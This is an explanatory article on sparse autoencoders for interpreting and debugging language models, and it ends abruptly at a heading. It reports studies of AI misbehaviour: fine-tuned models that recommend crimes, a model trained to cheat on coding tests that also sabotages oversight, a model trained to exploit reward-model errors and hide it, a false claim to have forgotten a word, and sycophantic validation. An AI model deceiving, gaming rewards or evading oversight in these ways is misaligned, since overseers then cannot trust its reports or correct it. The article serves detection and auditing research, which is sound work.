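# Sparse autoencoder features for debugging models, reducing bias and supporting safe deployment

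## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why might its features help with a faulty or biased model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained to represent the internal activity of another neural network as a combination of a few active units, called features, out of thousands or millions. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a single concept, such as text in Arabic script or a bug in code. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by studying its internal workings. Most of the research concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots.

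Tests on a model's outputs can show that the model writes faulty code or treats men and women differently, but they seldom show which part of the computation is responsible. If the model's internal activity could be separated into parts that people can name, an engineer could look for the part at fault and perhaps switch it off.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. An activation with 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a fixed pattern across the numbers is a direction in that space. In many layers, each number is the output of one neuron.

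Interpreting a network one neuron at a time usually works poorly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. An engineer who finds such a neuron active during a failure learns very little from it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. One neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

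The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active concept makes others look faintly active too. This interference does little harm if each concept is rare, because two of them are seldom active at once.

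In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced superposition. They trained tiny networks to represent five artificial features, of unequal importance, in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. The experiment proves that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

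A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that can only be on or off, in a model facing four equally common contexts that each call for a different next word. The model's average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires in only one context and about 0.7 if it fires in two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Partly for this reason, the team gave up trying to build language models whose neurons each had a single meaning from the start, and turned to decomposing the activations of models already trained.

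### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If concepts are directions, finding them is a case of dictionary learning: given a great many vectors, find a set of directions such that each vector is a sum of only a few. An SAE is a cheap way of doing this approximately. In the notation of Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, it has two halves:

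encoder: z = f(h)

decoder: ĥ = b + Dz

Here h is the activation and z is a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. The columns of D are the feature directions, which together make up the dictionary, and b is a constant offset. The encoder f typically multiplies h by a learned matrix, adds an offset and sets negative results to zero (an operation called ReLU). The decoder's output ĥ is the attempted reconstruction of h. Training leaves the original model alone and adjusts only the SAE, so as to make this loss small on average:

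loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Ω(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, Ω, penalises codes with too many active features, and λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the designer will give up for a sparser code.

SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. An L1 penalty on the sum of the feature strengths discourages needless features but also weakens useful ones. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each activation. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-4. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) presents JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each feature, zero anything below it, and penalise the number of active features instead of their strength.

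In a two-dimensional example, b is zero, the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). The activation is exactly 1.2 units of the first feature plus 1.6 of the second, but it is also exactly two units of the third feature alone, since 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Both descriptions have zero reconstruction error, but the L1 sparsity penalty is 2.8λ for the two-feature description and 2λ for the one-feature description, so the penalty favours the latter. The example also shows why single neurons are misleading. The first neuron's value is 1.2 here, and it would be the same if the first feature were active at strength 1.2 and the third were absent.

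If the encoder returns 1.9 for the third feature instead of 2, the reconstruction is (1.14, 1.52), which leaves an error of (0.06, 0.08). An L1 penalty with λ = 0.2 causes this error, because the loss for an activation z is (2 − z)² + 0.2z, which is smallest at z = 1.9.

An SAE is trained without concept labels, and its loss doesn't measure whether its features are meaningful. It can score well on reconstruction and sparsity even if its features make no sense to a person, so researchers have to check separately what the features mean.

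### How features get their labels

Training a sparse autoencoder produces features that are numbered but not labelled. To interpret a feature, researchers usually start by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and looking for what they share. Bricken and colleagues studied one feature that seemed to respond to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. When the feature was barely active, 25% of the tokens were Arabic script, compared with 98% when it was strongly active. Someone who looked only at the top examples would therefore overestimate how specific the feature is to Arabic script.

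A feature also affects what the model writes next, which gives an independent check because the SAE isn't trained on the model's outputs. The Arabic feature raised the probability of Arabic characters. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found a feature active on certain apostrophes. When they removed it, the predicted probability of the letter "s", as in "let's", dropped most.

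A dictionary has too many features for people to label by hand, so a language model usually reads some passages that activate each feature and proposes a label. A model then uses the label to predict where the feature will be active in new text, and the label's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Cunningham and colleagues list GPT-4's labels for the first five features of one dictionary. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, a label about words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means its predictions tended slightly in the wrong direction. A high score can also be misleading. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the much broader label "stop" still scored well. It is best to treat a label as a hypothesis about a feature,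 as Lamsiyah and colleagues do.

Features seem easier to understand than neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a rater scored 412 samples from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and 0 meant the rater could not form a guess. The rater was one of the paper's authors and the model was very small, but features also scored higher than neurons under automated scoring.

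### Reading, attributing, editing and comparing

An engineer with a labelled dictionary can do four things with a feature. The simplest is to read it, which means recording when it is active and how strongly. A monitoring system might raise an alarm whenever the activation of a feature for dangerous content passes a set level.

Attribution uses gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular output. How strongly a feature is active is a poor guide to that contribution. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) gave Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers mattered to the answer, Sacramento, but ranked only 97th and 70th by activity. Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were also among the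 ten whose removal had the largest effect, compared with only three of the ten most active features. Templeton and colleagues admit that they picked a favourable example.

Researchers can test such an estimate directly by editing the model's activations. Ablation means setting a feature to zero, or to its average value, to see what depends on it. Steering means adding or subtracting a direction in the activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour. A common form of steering is to "clamp" a feature, which means holding it at a chosen strength.

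The way an edit enters the model matters a good deal. The tempting method is to encode the activation, change the feature strengths from z to z′, and hand the model the new reconstruction b + Dz′. But this also throws away the reconstruction error, everything in h that the SAE failed to capture. In the small example, an engineer who changed no feature at all would still turn (1.2, 1.6) into (1.14, 1.52). Any change in behaviour would then mix the effect of the edit with the damage from an imperfect SAE. The remedy is to add only the difference:

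h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

If z′ equals z, the activation does not change. Ablating the third feature in the example subtracts 1.9 × (0.6, 0.8) from the activation and leaves the error of (0.06, 0.08) in place.

The part of the activation that an SAE discards can be substantial in a large model. When Gao and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older measure that uses the loss after deleting the activation as its baseline, so a high score on that measure does not rule out serious damage. Templeton and colleagues used the error-preserving form for their steering experiments.

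An edit can still be unrealistic even when it preserves the error. Templeton and colleagues typically had to clamp features beyond any value seen in the SAE's training data to get interesting results. Such an experiment shows how the model behaves when someone forces the feature, which may differ from the feature's effect in ordinary use.

The last operation, called model diffing, is to compare features across models, such as a model before and after a round of training. Bricken and colleagues gave early evidence that this may be feasible. They trained two copies of their small model from different random starting points, gave each its own SAE, and used correlation to look for matching features. The Arabic feature had a match in the second model, with a correlation of 0.91.

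### Simpler rivals

Each of these operations can be done more simply without a sparse autoencoder. An engineer can change a model's behaviour with a prompt, such as an instruction to ignore an applicant's sex, which requires no training. The usual tool for detecting a property is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled examples. An even simpler tool is the difference-in-means direction, which is the average activation on examples with the property minus the average on examples without it. It can be used to detect the property or, when added to the activations, to steer the model.

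A probe may pick up information that is present in the activations but doesn't affect the model's answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests for this by ablating the features a probe relies on and, separately, the features the model's output is sensitive to, with random sets of the same size as controls. An SAE feature chosen only because it tracks a property may also have no effect on the answer.

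Templeton and colleagues argue that SAEs have two advantages over probes. First, an SAE is trained once and yields millions of directions, whereas a probe may need a new dataset for each concept. Second, an SAE can find concepts nobody thought to look for, which a probe cannot do because someone must first supply the labels. In a small comparison, they also built directions from the same few examples they had used to find their features. They could not interpret any of these directions, and most failed to steer the model as intended. But this method depends on averaging, so a few examples are a hard test of it, and Templeton and colleagues do not claim that the result holds with more data.

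SAEs do worse in other comparisons. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a benchmark on making a model answer in a chosen language, where a difference-in-means direction computed on the raw activations scored 84.5 and one computed on SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods acted at different layers, so the gap may not be due to the SAE alone. Even so, training an SAE is justified only if its features work better than a prompt or a probe that takes an afternoon to build.

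### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Dictionary learning is older than language models; Olshausen and Field used it in the 1990s to study natural images. It has been popular in interpretability since the autumn of 2023. That September, Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. In October, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of a model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on eight billion of its activations and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. Nobody yet knew whether the method would work on a commercial model.

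*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton and colleagues, May 2024) describes three SAEs, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, trained on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in public use. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Increasing the number of features left many unused. About 65% of those in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

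Some of the features looked directly relevant to faults. One was active on a misspelt variable name in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Clamping it to a high value on correct code made the model invent an error message. When it was clamped to a negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug.

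Another feature, labeled "gender bias awareness", was active on discussions of gender imbalance in professions. When asked to complete a sentence about a nurse, the model normally used a mixture of "he" and "she". With the feature clamped to five times its maximum, the model used only "she" and "her", and remarked that nursing has historically been a female occupation. Many people would have expected the opposite from the feature's label. Knowing what a feature responds to is not enough to predict which way amplifying it will shift the output.

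The best-known example involves deception. Templeton and colleagues asked the model to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, although it cannot. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the reply. Clamping that feature to twice its maximum activation made the model repeat the word and explain that it could not forget it. They used one prompt, chosen because it reliably produced a false reply, so the experiment does not show how often the same edit would work elsewhere.

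This work led to three practical claims. The first is that features should help an engineer debug a model by tracing a wrong answer to its source, if they show the intermediate steps of the computation. The code and deception examples make this plausible, though the researchers already knew what was wrong in both cases.

Using features to remove bias comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which traced how features combine to produce an output and then ablated those that people judged irrelevant to a classifier's task. This worked significantly better than ablating neurons, even though the neuron method had an unfair advantage. Ablating features is appealing because a person can identify an unwanted cue from the feature labels and remove it, without first collecting a dataset in which the cue is absent.

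The most ambitious claim is that features could give evidence that a system is safe to release. Templeton and colleagues hope for a "test set for safety", a way to tell whether a model that behaves well in training will continue to do so in use. This requires an analysis that holds on inputs unlike those the SAE was trained on. They saw some encouraging signs. Features learned from text alone were also active on matching images, and the feature for security flaws was active on both vulnerable code and abstract discussion of vulnerabilities. But they said they had only found features that were "plausibly useful for safety", and had not yet shown that any of them actually was.

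## How do features point to the cause of a misbehaviour?

Debugging is easiest to study when engineers know the fault, can reproduce it, and only need to find its cause. To show that a feature caused it, they must show that the feature is active when the model misbehaves, that it can produce the misbehaviour, and that it did so in the case at hand. The last requirement is met if the model would have behaved well had the feature stayed at its usual level. These findings are easy to confuse. Many features are active during a fault without contributing to it, and a feature that can produce a fault may have been inactive when the fault occurred.

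### Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o

The best-studied case began in 2025, when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on a small dataset of insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice did not have this effect. The team asked each model 44 open-ended questions and had GPT-4o grade the answers. The misalignment score is the percentage of answers that showed intent to harm or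 control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

Nothing in the training data explains why bad car advice should lead to bank robbery, so the team compared the model's features before and after fine-tuning. They used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, the version that precedes chatbot training. The comparison went as follows:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the 44 questions, average each feature's activation over the tokens, and subtract one average from the other.
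2. Rank the features by how much their activation rose, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original model with each of these at one fixed strength, grade the answers, and keep the 40 features that cause the most misalignment.
4. For each of the 40, try 15 strengths and choose the highest at which no more than 10% of answers are incoherent.
5. Subtract the best features from the misaligned models, to see whether their behaviour improves.
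6. Read the passages that activate these features most strongly.

This left ten features, each numbered by its rank in step 2. The strongest was #10, which the team named the "toxic persona". It was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary documents and on jailbreaks in chats. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and the feature was especially active on those that tell the model to play an unscrupulous character. Its peak activation separated such prompts from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.96. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Steering with the feature made GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain. Six of the other nine features related to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

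A large change in a feature's activation was a poor sign that it could cause the behaviour. None of the nine features whose activation rose most made the final list, while one that ranked 573rd did.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found the same in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared a version of each model trained on bad advice with one trained on good advice in the same field. This cancels out changes that any training in that field would cause. They read the labels of the features that had shifted most and picked 126 that sounded relevant. Only 25, about 20%, made a well-behaved model misaligned, and a feature's rank by change in activation did not correlate with its effect.

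Choosing features by their labels worked better than choosing them at random, even though four out of five choices were wrong. For three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 features drawn at random from the same lists of most-shifted features. These produced coherent misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features chosen by label.

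### Features that weakened

Fine-tuning on bad advice also makes some features less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, applies the same procedure to the 1,000 features whose activation fell most. It reverses the test by adding each feature back to the misaligned models.

Adding #-1, the feature that had weakened most, worked best. It brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model, whereas the other features that reduced misalignment also made the answers less coherent. Feature #-1 is active on web pages with instructional writing like that in consumer guides. In chats, it is most active on the marker that opens each assistant reply, and OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" feature. Several of the other effective features also relate to answering questions or giving advice.

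However, subtracting these features from the original model had only a limited effect. The toxic persona feature could make a model more or less misaligned, while many of the weakened features worked well in only one direction. OpenAI interprets this to mean that the misaligned personas drive the behaviour and the assistant features protect against it.

A feature can suppress a fault without having helped cause it, just as aspirin can cure a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. Subtracting an assistant feature does little harm by itself, so the weakening of that feature is unlikely to fully explain the misbehaviour.

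### Did the toxic persona cause the misalignment?

The evidence that the toxic persona feature causes misalignment is stronger. Its activation rose in all the misaligned models that Wang and colleagues examined, and the size of the rise perfectly separated misaligned models from well-behaved ones. Adding the feature to the original model caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them less misaligned.

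The team also found a reason training would strengthen the feature. When they added it to the original model, the model became better at predicting the answers in every bad-advice dataset and worse at predicting those in almost all the good-advice ones. Their explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones, from its original training text. Strengthening a malicious character is an easy way to fit bad advice about cars, but it also changes what the model says about unrelated subjects, such as robbing banks.

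Even so, the steering results do not show that this one feature was responsible. Wang and colleagues subtracted it at whatever strength worked best, rather than returning it to its level before fine-tuning. No fine-tuned model behaved the way a model does when steered with a single feature. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Several features probably contributed, in proportions that depended on the training data.

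Results from open models give further reason for caution, because a feature that can produce a misbehaviour is not necessarily responsible for it. In Gemma 3 27B, Google's open model, Vetter and colleagues found that steering with a feature for harmful jailbreak personas produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, while fine-tuning on bad advice never produced them more than 35% of the time. Steering can therefore create a worse fault than the one under investigation. In Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, subtracting the feature that was best at causing misalignment did not reliably remove it.

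Retraining also separates them. Wang and colleagues took the model they had made misaligned with insecure code and retrained it on correct answers. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. Correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%, but left some effects of the insecure code in place. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, and its toxic persona feature became less active but did not return to its original level.

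The feature can also become more active before any misbehaviour is visible. Its activation rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although misalignment did not appear until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. It was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but did worse on separate tests of deception and of sabotaging oversight. Wang and colleagues see this as a possible early warning. It may well be one, but an engineer who finds the feature somewhat more active cannot conclude that it is producing bad answers.

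This was also a fairly easy investigation, by the team's account. They knew what the misbehaviour was, could trigger it with a ready-made set of questions, and had a copy of the model from before a short, narrow round of training. Looking for a fault that nobody has noticed is much harder.

### Latent attribution

Comparing two models has two drawbacks for debugging. It requires a well-behaved version of the faulty model, which may not exist, and it selects features by change in activation, which is only loosely related to what they do. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, avoid both. Their method needs only one model that sometimes misbehaves and sometimes doesn't. ("Latent" is their word for a feature.)

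Take a prompt and a bad completion, meaning a reply that shows the fault. Let a be the activation at one token of the prompt, ā the average activation over a large set of prompts, and d the direction of one feature, scaled to length one. The product a·d measures how far the activation extends along that direction. Let L be the model's loss on the completion, which is higher the less probable the model finds it. If the feature helped to cause the completion, then moving a·d back to its average value should make the completion less probable and raise the loss:

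ΔL = L(with a·d replaced by ā·d) − L(unchanged)

Measuring this directly would take a separate run of the model for each of some two million features. Attribution replaces all those runs with an estimate from the gradient g, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each number in the activation changes. One backward pass through the network yields g, and g·d is then the slope of the loss along the feature's direction. The ablation moves the activation a distance of (ā − a)·d. Over a short distance, the change in the loss is roughly the slope times the distance:

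ΔL ≈ (g·d)((ā − a)·d) = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d) = δ

Suppose the slope g·d is −0.5, so each extra unit of the feature lowers the loss on the bad completion by 0.5. Suppose also that the activation is 2 units above its average along d. Then δ = −(−0.5)(2) = 1.0, so ablating the feature should raise the loss by about 1.0. If the loss uses natural logarithms, this would make the bad completion about 2.7 times less probable.

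A feature with a high score might support any reply to this prompt, not just the faulty one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore sample a good completion of the same prompt and subtract the feature's score for that completion. If the slope for the good completion is −0.1, its δ is 0.2 and the difference is 0.8. Only the slopes differ between the two completions; the activation excess is 2 for both, because the prompt comes before the reply and its activations are the same either way. The table compares this feature, A, with three others.

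| Feature | Slope, bad completion | Slope, good completion | Activation excess | δ, bad | δ, good | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: active, favours the bad reply | −0.5 | −0.1 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B: very active, affects neither reply | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: could cause the bad reply, but is at its average level | −3 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: active, favours both replies equally | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

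Ranking the features by activation would put B first, while ranking them by gradient alone would put C first. C might be the best feature for steering the model into misbehaving, but it played no part in this reply. Attribution identifies features that were both active and influential. This is also why Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using completions that the model itself has sampled rather than text someone else wrote. They average the scores over the tokens of each prompt and then over many pairs of completions, which reduces the influence of any one prompt's wording.

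### How far to trust the estimate

The formula assumes that the slope stays roughly constant between a·d and its average value. If the feature is so active that its effect has levelled off, the slope and δ are both close to zero, even if removing the feature would change the reply. Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge this and mention more elaborate methods that evaluate the slope at several points between those two values.

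Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, checked gradient estimates of this kind against real ablations in versions of GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. When ablating a feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted in 91% to 97% of cases whether the answer would become more or less probable. A linear probe, which learns how a feature's activity varies with the output, was right in only 17% to 35%. Their probe probably scored so low partly because it reads only the last token, so it predicts no change for a feature that is active only on earlier ones.

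In one example, Gemma 2 9B had to complete a sentence about the language people commonly speak in Turkey, and gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that ranked first by a statistical measure of its activity barely changed this probability, while ablating the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Estimates from the gradient were close to both results. Guo and colleagues also prove that more data of the same kind would not generally solve the problem, because ordinary prompts only show how a model responds to activations that occur naturally. Two models could respond identically to all of those and still respond differently when an edit produces activations outside that set.

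These tests measured the probability of a set answer, which is simpler than a long malicious reply. The estimate can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the feature itself. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), most of the error in this type of attribution comes from how later layers respond to a change. The paper offers a correction that accounts for the curvature of the loss. This correction works in models of up to 9 billion parameters but has not yet been scaled to SAE features.

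Overlapping feature directions cause a further difficulty. Dupre la Tour and Mossing leave out the SAE's encoder and use the projection a·d in place of the feature's own strength. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the activation (1.2, 1.6) consisted only of two units of the third feature, yet its projection onto the first feature's direction is 1.2. A feature's score can therefore reflect the activity of other features whose directions overlap with its own. Because of this, and because δ is only an estimate, the highest-scoring features still have to pass a steering test.

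### Two faults and one "provocative" feature

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on two faulty models. The first had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned, as in the earlier study. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and acceptable completions and selected the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution. The words most closely associated with these features included "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent". The second model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. For this model, they used 148 pairs and again selected the top 100 features.

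They then subtracted each feature from the faulty model and added it to a separate, well-behaved one. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 features whose activation differed most between the two models. In both cases, the attribution list contained more features that could reduce or produce the fault, and the average effect was larger. Many of its features also had effects outside the usual range for randomly chosen features.

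The same feature came first in both lists. It is most active on long, emotionally charged political argument, and steering with it makes the model aggressive and inflammatory, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. Of all the features tested, it also produced the largest increases in both faults, 53% for misalignment and 40% for undesirable validation. An engineer would have had little reason to suspect that flattering a user and recommending crimes were related.

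Both percentages come from adding the feature to a well-behaved model, so they measure what the feature can do. The evidence that it contributed to the original bad replies is its attribution score, which is an estimate. A more direct test would rerun the prompts that produced those replies with the feature returned to its average level, and count how many replies changed.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing also didn't compare their features with simpler methods, only with other SAE features. The formula for δ works just as well with a direction from any other source, so they could have scored a difference-in-means direction built from the same 35 or 148 pairs. That would have been a strong baseline, because Soligo and colleagues had already found such a direction for emergent misalignment in 2025. Adding it made a well-behaved model misaligned, and ablating it improved many different misaligned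 models.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested a cause of misalignment without using an SAE. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, read identical replies after two instructions, one presenting the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. The differences between the activations gave a small set of persona directions. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the model without this fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

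This is better evidence of the cause than steering a finished model, because the fault did not develop when the persona directions were unavailable. But the intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may simply have made the training ineffective. Nadaf also tested only one model.

The SAE may help by giving researchers the idea of looking for a persona, which Nadaf had to bring to the experiment. Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with an SAE than with simpler methods, but they give no measurements to support this.

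### Why a model invents an answer

Factual errors are a more ordinary fault. When asked about an obscure person, a language model may admit that it doesn't know or may make something up. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features in Google's Gemma 2 models that track whether the model recognises an entity. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then selected features that were active on one group and not the other across all four types. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

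To test whether these features affected the model's behaviour, the team strengthened them in the chat version of the smaller, 2-billion-parameter Gemma model while asking it 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown entity" feature made the model decline to answer almost every time. Strengthening the "known entity" feature made it decline slightly less often, and in one example it invented facts about a player who does not exist. The larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

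Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. Certain components in the later layers normally attend to the entity's name and retrieve facts about it. Strengthening the "unknown entity" feature reduced their attention to the name. These results all required strong steering, at about twice the typical size of the activations. They show that the features can control whether the model answers, but not that the features caused any particular invented answer.

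Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced one such answer from start to finish in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features activate and suppress one another on the way to a particular output. To make the graphs, they trained a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder, with 30 million features. Unlike an SAE, it predicts the output of the model's neurons, so its features can stand in for the neurons in a replacement model. The graph also contains "error nodes" for whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce. Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is a hypothesis about the real one. The team tested this hypothesis by strengthening or suppressing features in Claude itself.

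The graphs suggest that Claude declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active at the start of any conversation with a user, and "known answer" features suppress it when the model recognises the subject. When asked which sport Michael Batkin, an obscure name, plays, Claude said it could find no record of him. When the team strengthened the "known answer" features, Claude named a sport seemingly at random. For Michael Jordan, those features were active without intervention, and Claude answered correctly.

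They then asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. It seems that Claude recognised Karpathy's name and this was enough to suppress its usual refusal, even though it did not know any of his papers. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly suppressed the "known answer" features on this prompt, Claude eventually declined to answer.

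All three findings here concern the same error. The features were active when Claude made the mistake, strengthening them produced similar mistakes on other prompts, and suppressing them prevented this one. The evidence is weaker because the edits had to be large compared with the features' natural activity. The hypothesis also predicts that activating the "unknown name" features would make Claude decline the question about Jordan, but in another test it did not. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. The cases they published are also their successes, and the graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

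## Can features reveal faults that nobody has thought to test for?

In the cases described so far, researchers knew how the model was misbehaving before they examined its features. Unknown faults are harder to find, but in principle SAEs have their clearest advantage there, because an engineer can look through the active features for any that seem out of place. A probe needs labelled examples of a fault that someone already suspects.

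*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) distinguishes between acting on known concepts, which an engineer supplies to the method, and discovering unknown concepts, which the method produces as output. The paper accepts that SAEs may be less effective than simpler methods for acting on known concepts, but argues that this is no reason to stop using them to discover unknown ones.

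An audit that starts from features goes roughly like this:

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts that are not aimed at any particular fault.
2. Record the active features, and discard those that look like noise or that any normal model would show.
3. Use the labels of the remaining features to guess what might be wrong.
4. Write prompts on which the model should misbehave if the guess is right.
5. Count how often it does, and compare it with a normal model.

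Features can only suggest a fault, which then has to be tested for. In one example from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent used interpretability tools to hypothesize that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model.

Such audits are hard to evaluate because nobody has a full list of an ordinary model's faults, so nobody can count the ones an auditor missed. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it.

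### The auditing game

The best-known exercise of this kind is the auditing game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model was first trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate, and others were harmful, such as scoring replies lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. To win, an auditor must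 find the single motive behind the odd habits, not just list them.

Four teams of researchers played without knowing the hidden objective, and three of them found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Four teams are too few to show how much any one tool contributed, especially since auditors differ in skill and cannot play again once they know the answer. Anthropic therefore repeated the game in 2025 with AI agents, which can start over without knowing the answer as often as needed.

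A single agent won 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the win rate to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data by meaning were key to winning. These figures may somewhat overstate how well the agents perform, because Anthropic had also used this game while developing them.

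The SAE's contribution depended on its training data. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the invented study, but failed with one trained on a collection without those documents. The SAE may therefore have been a complicated way to search for the incriminating text. Auditors need that text to train the SAE that worked, but if they have it, they can search it directly. Although an SAE needs no labels, it may never learn a feature for a concept that is rare or missing in its training data.

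### Natural language autoencoders

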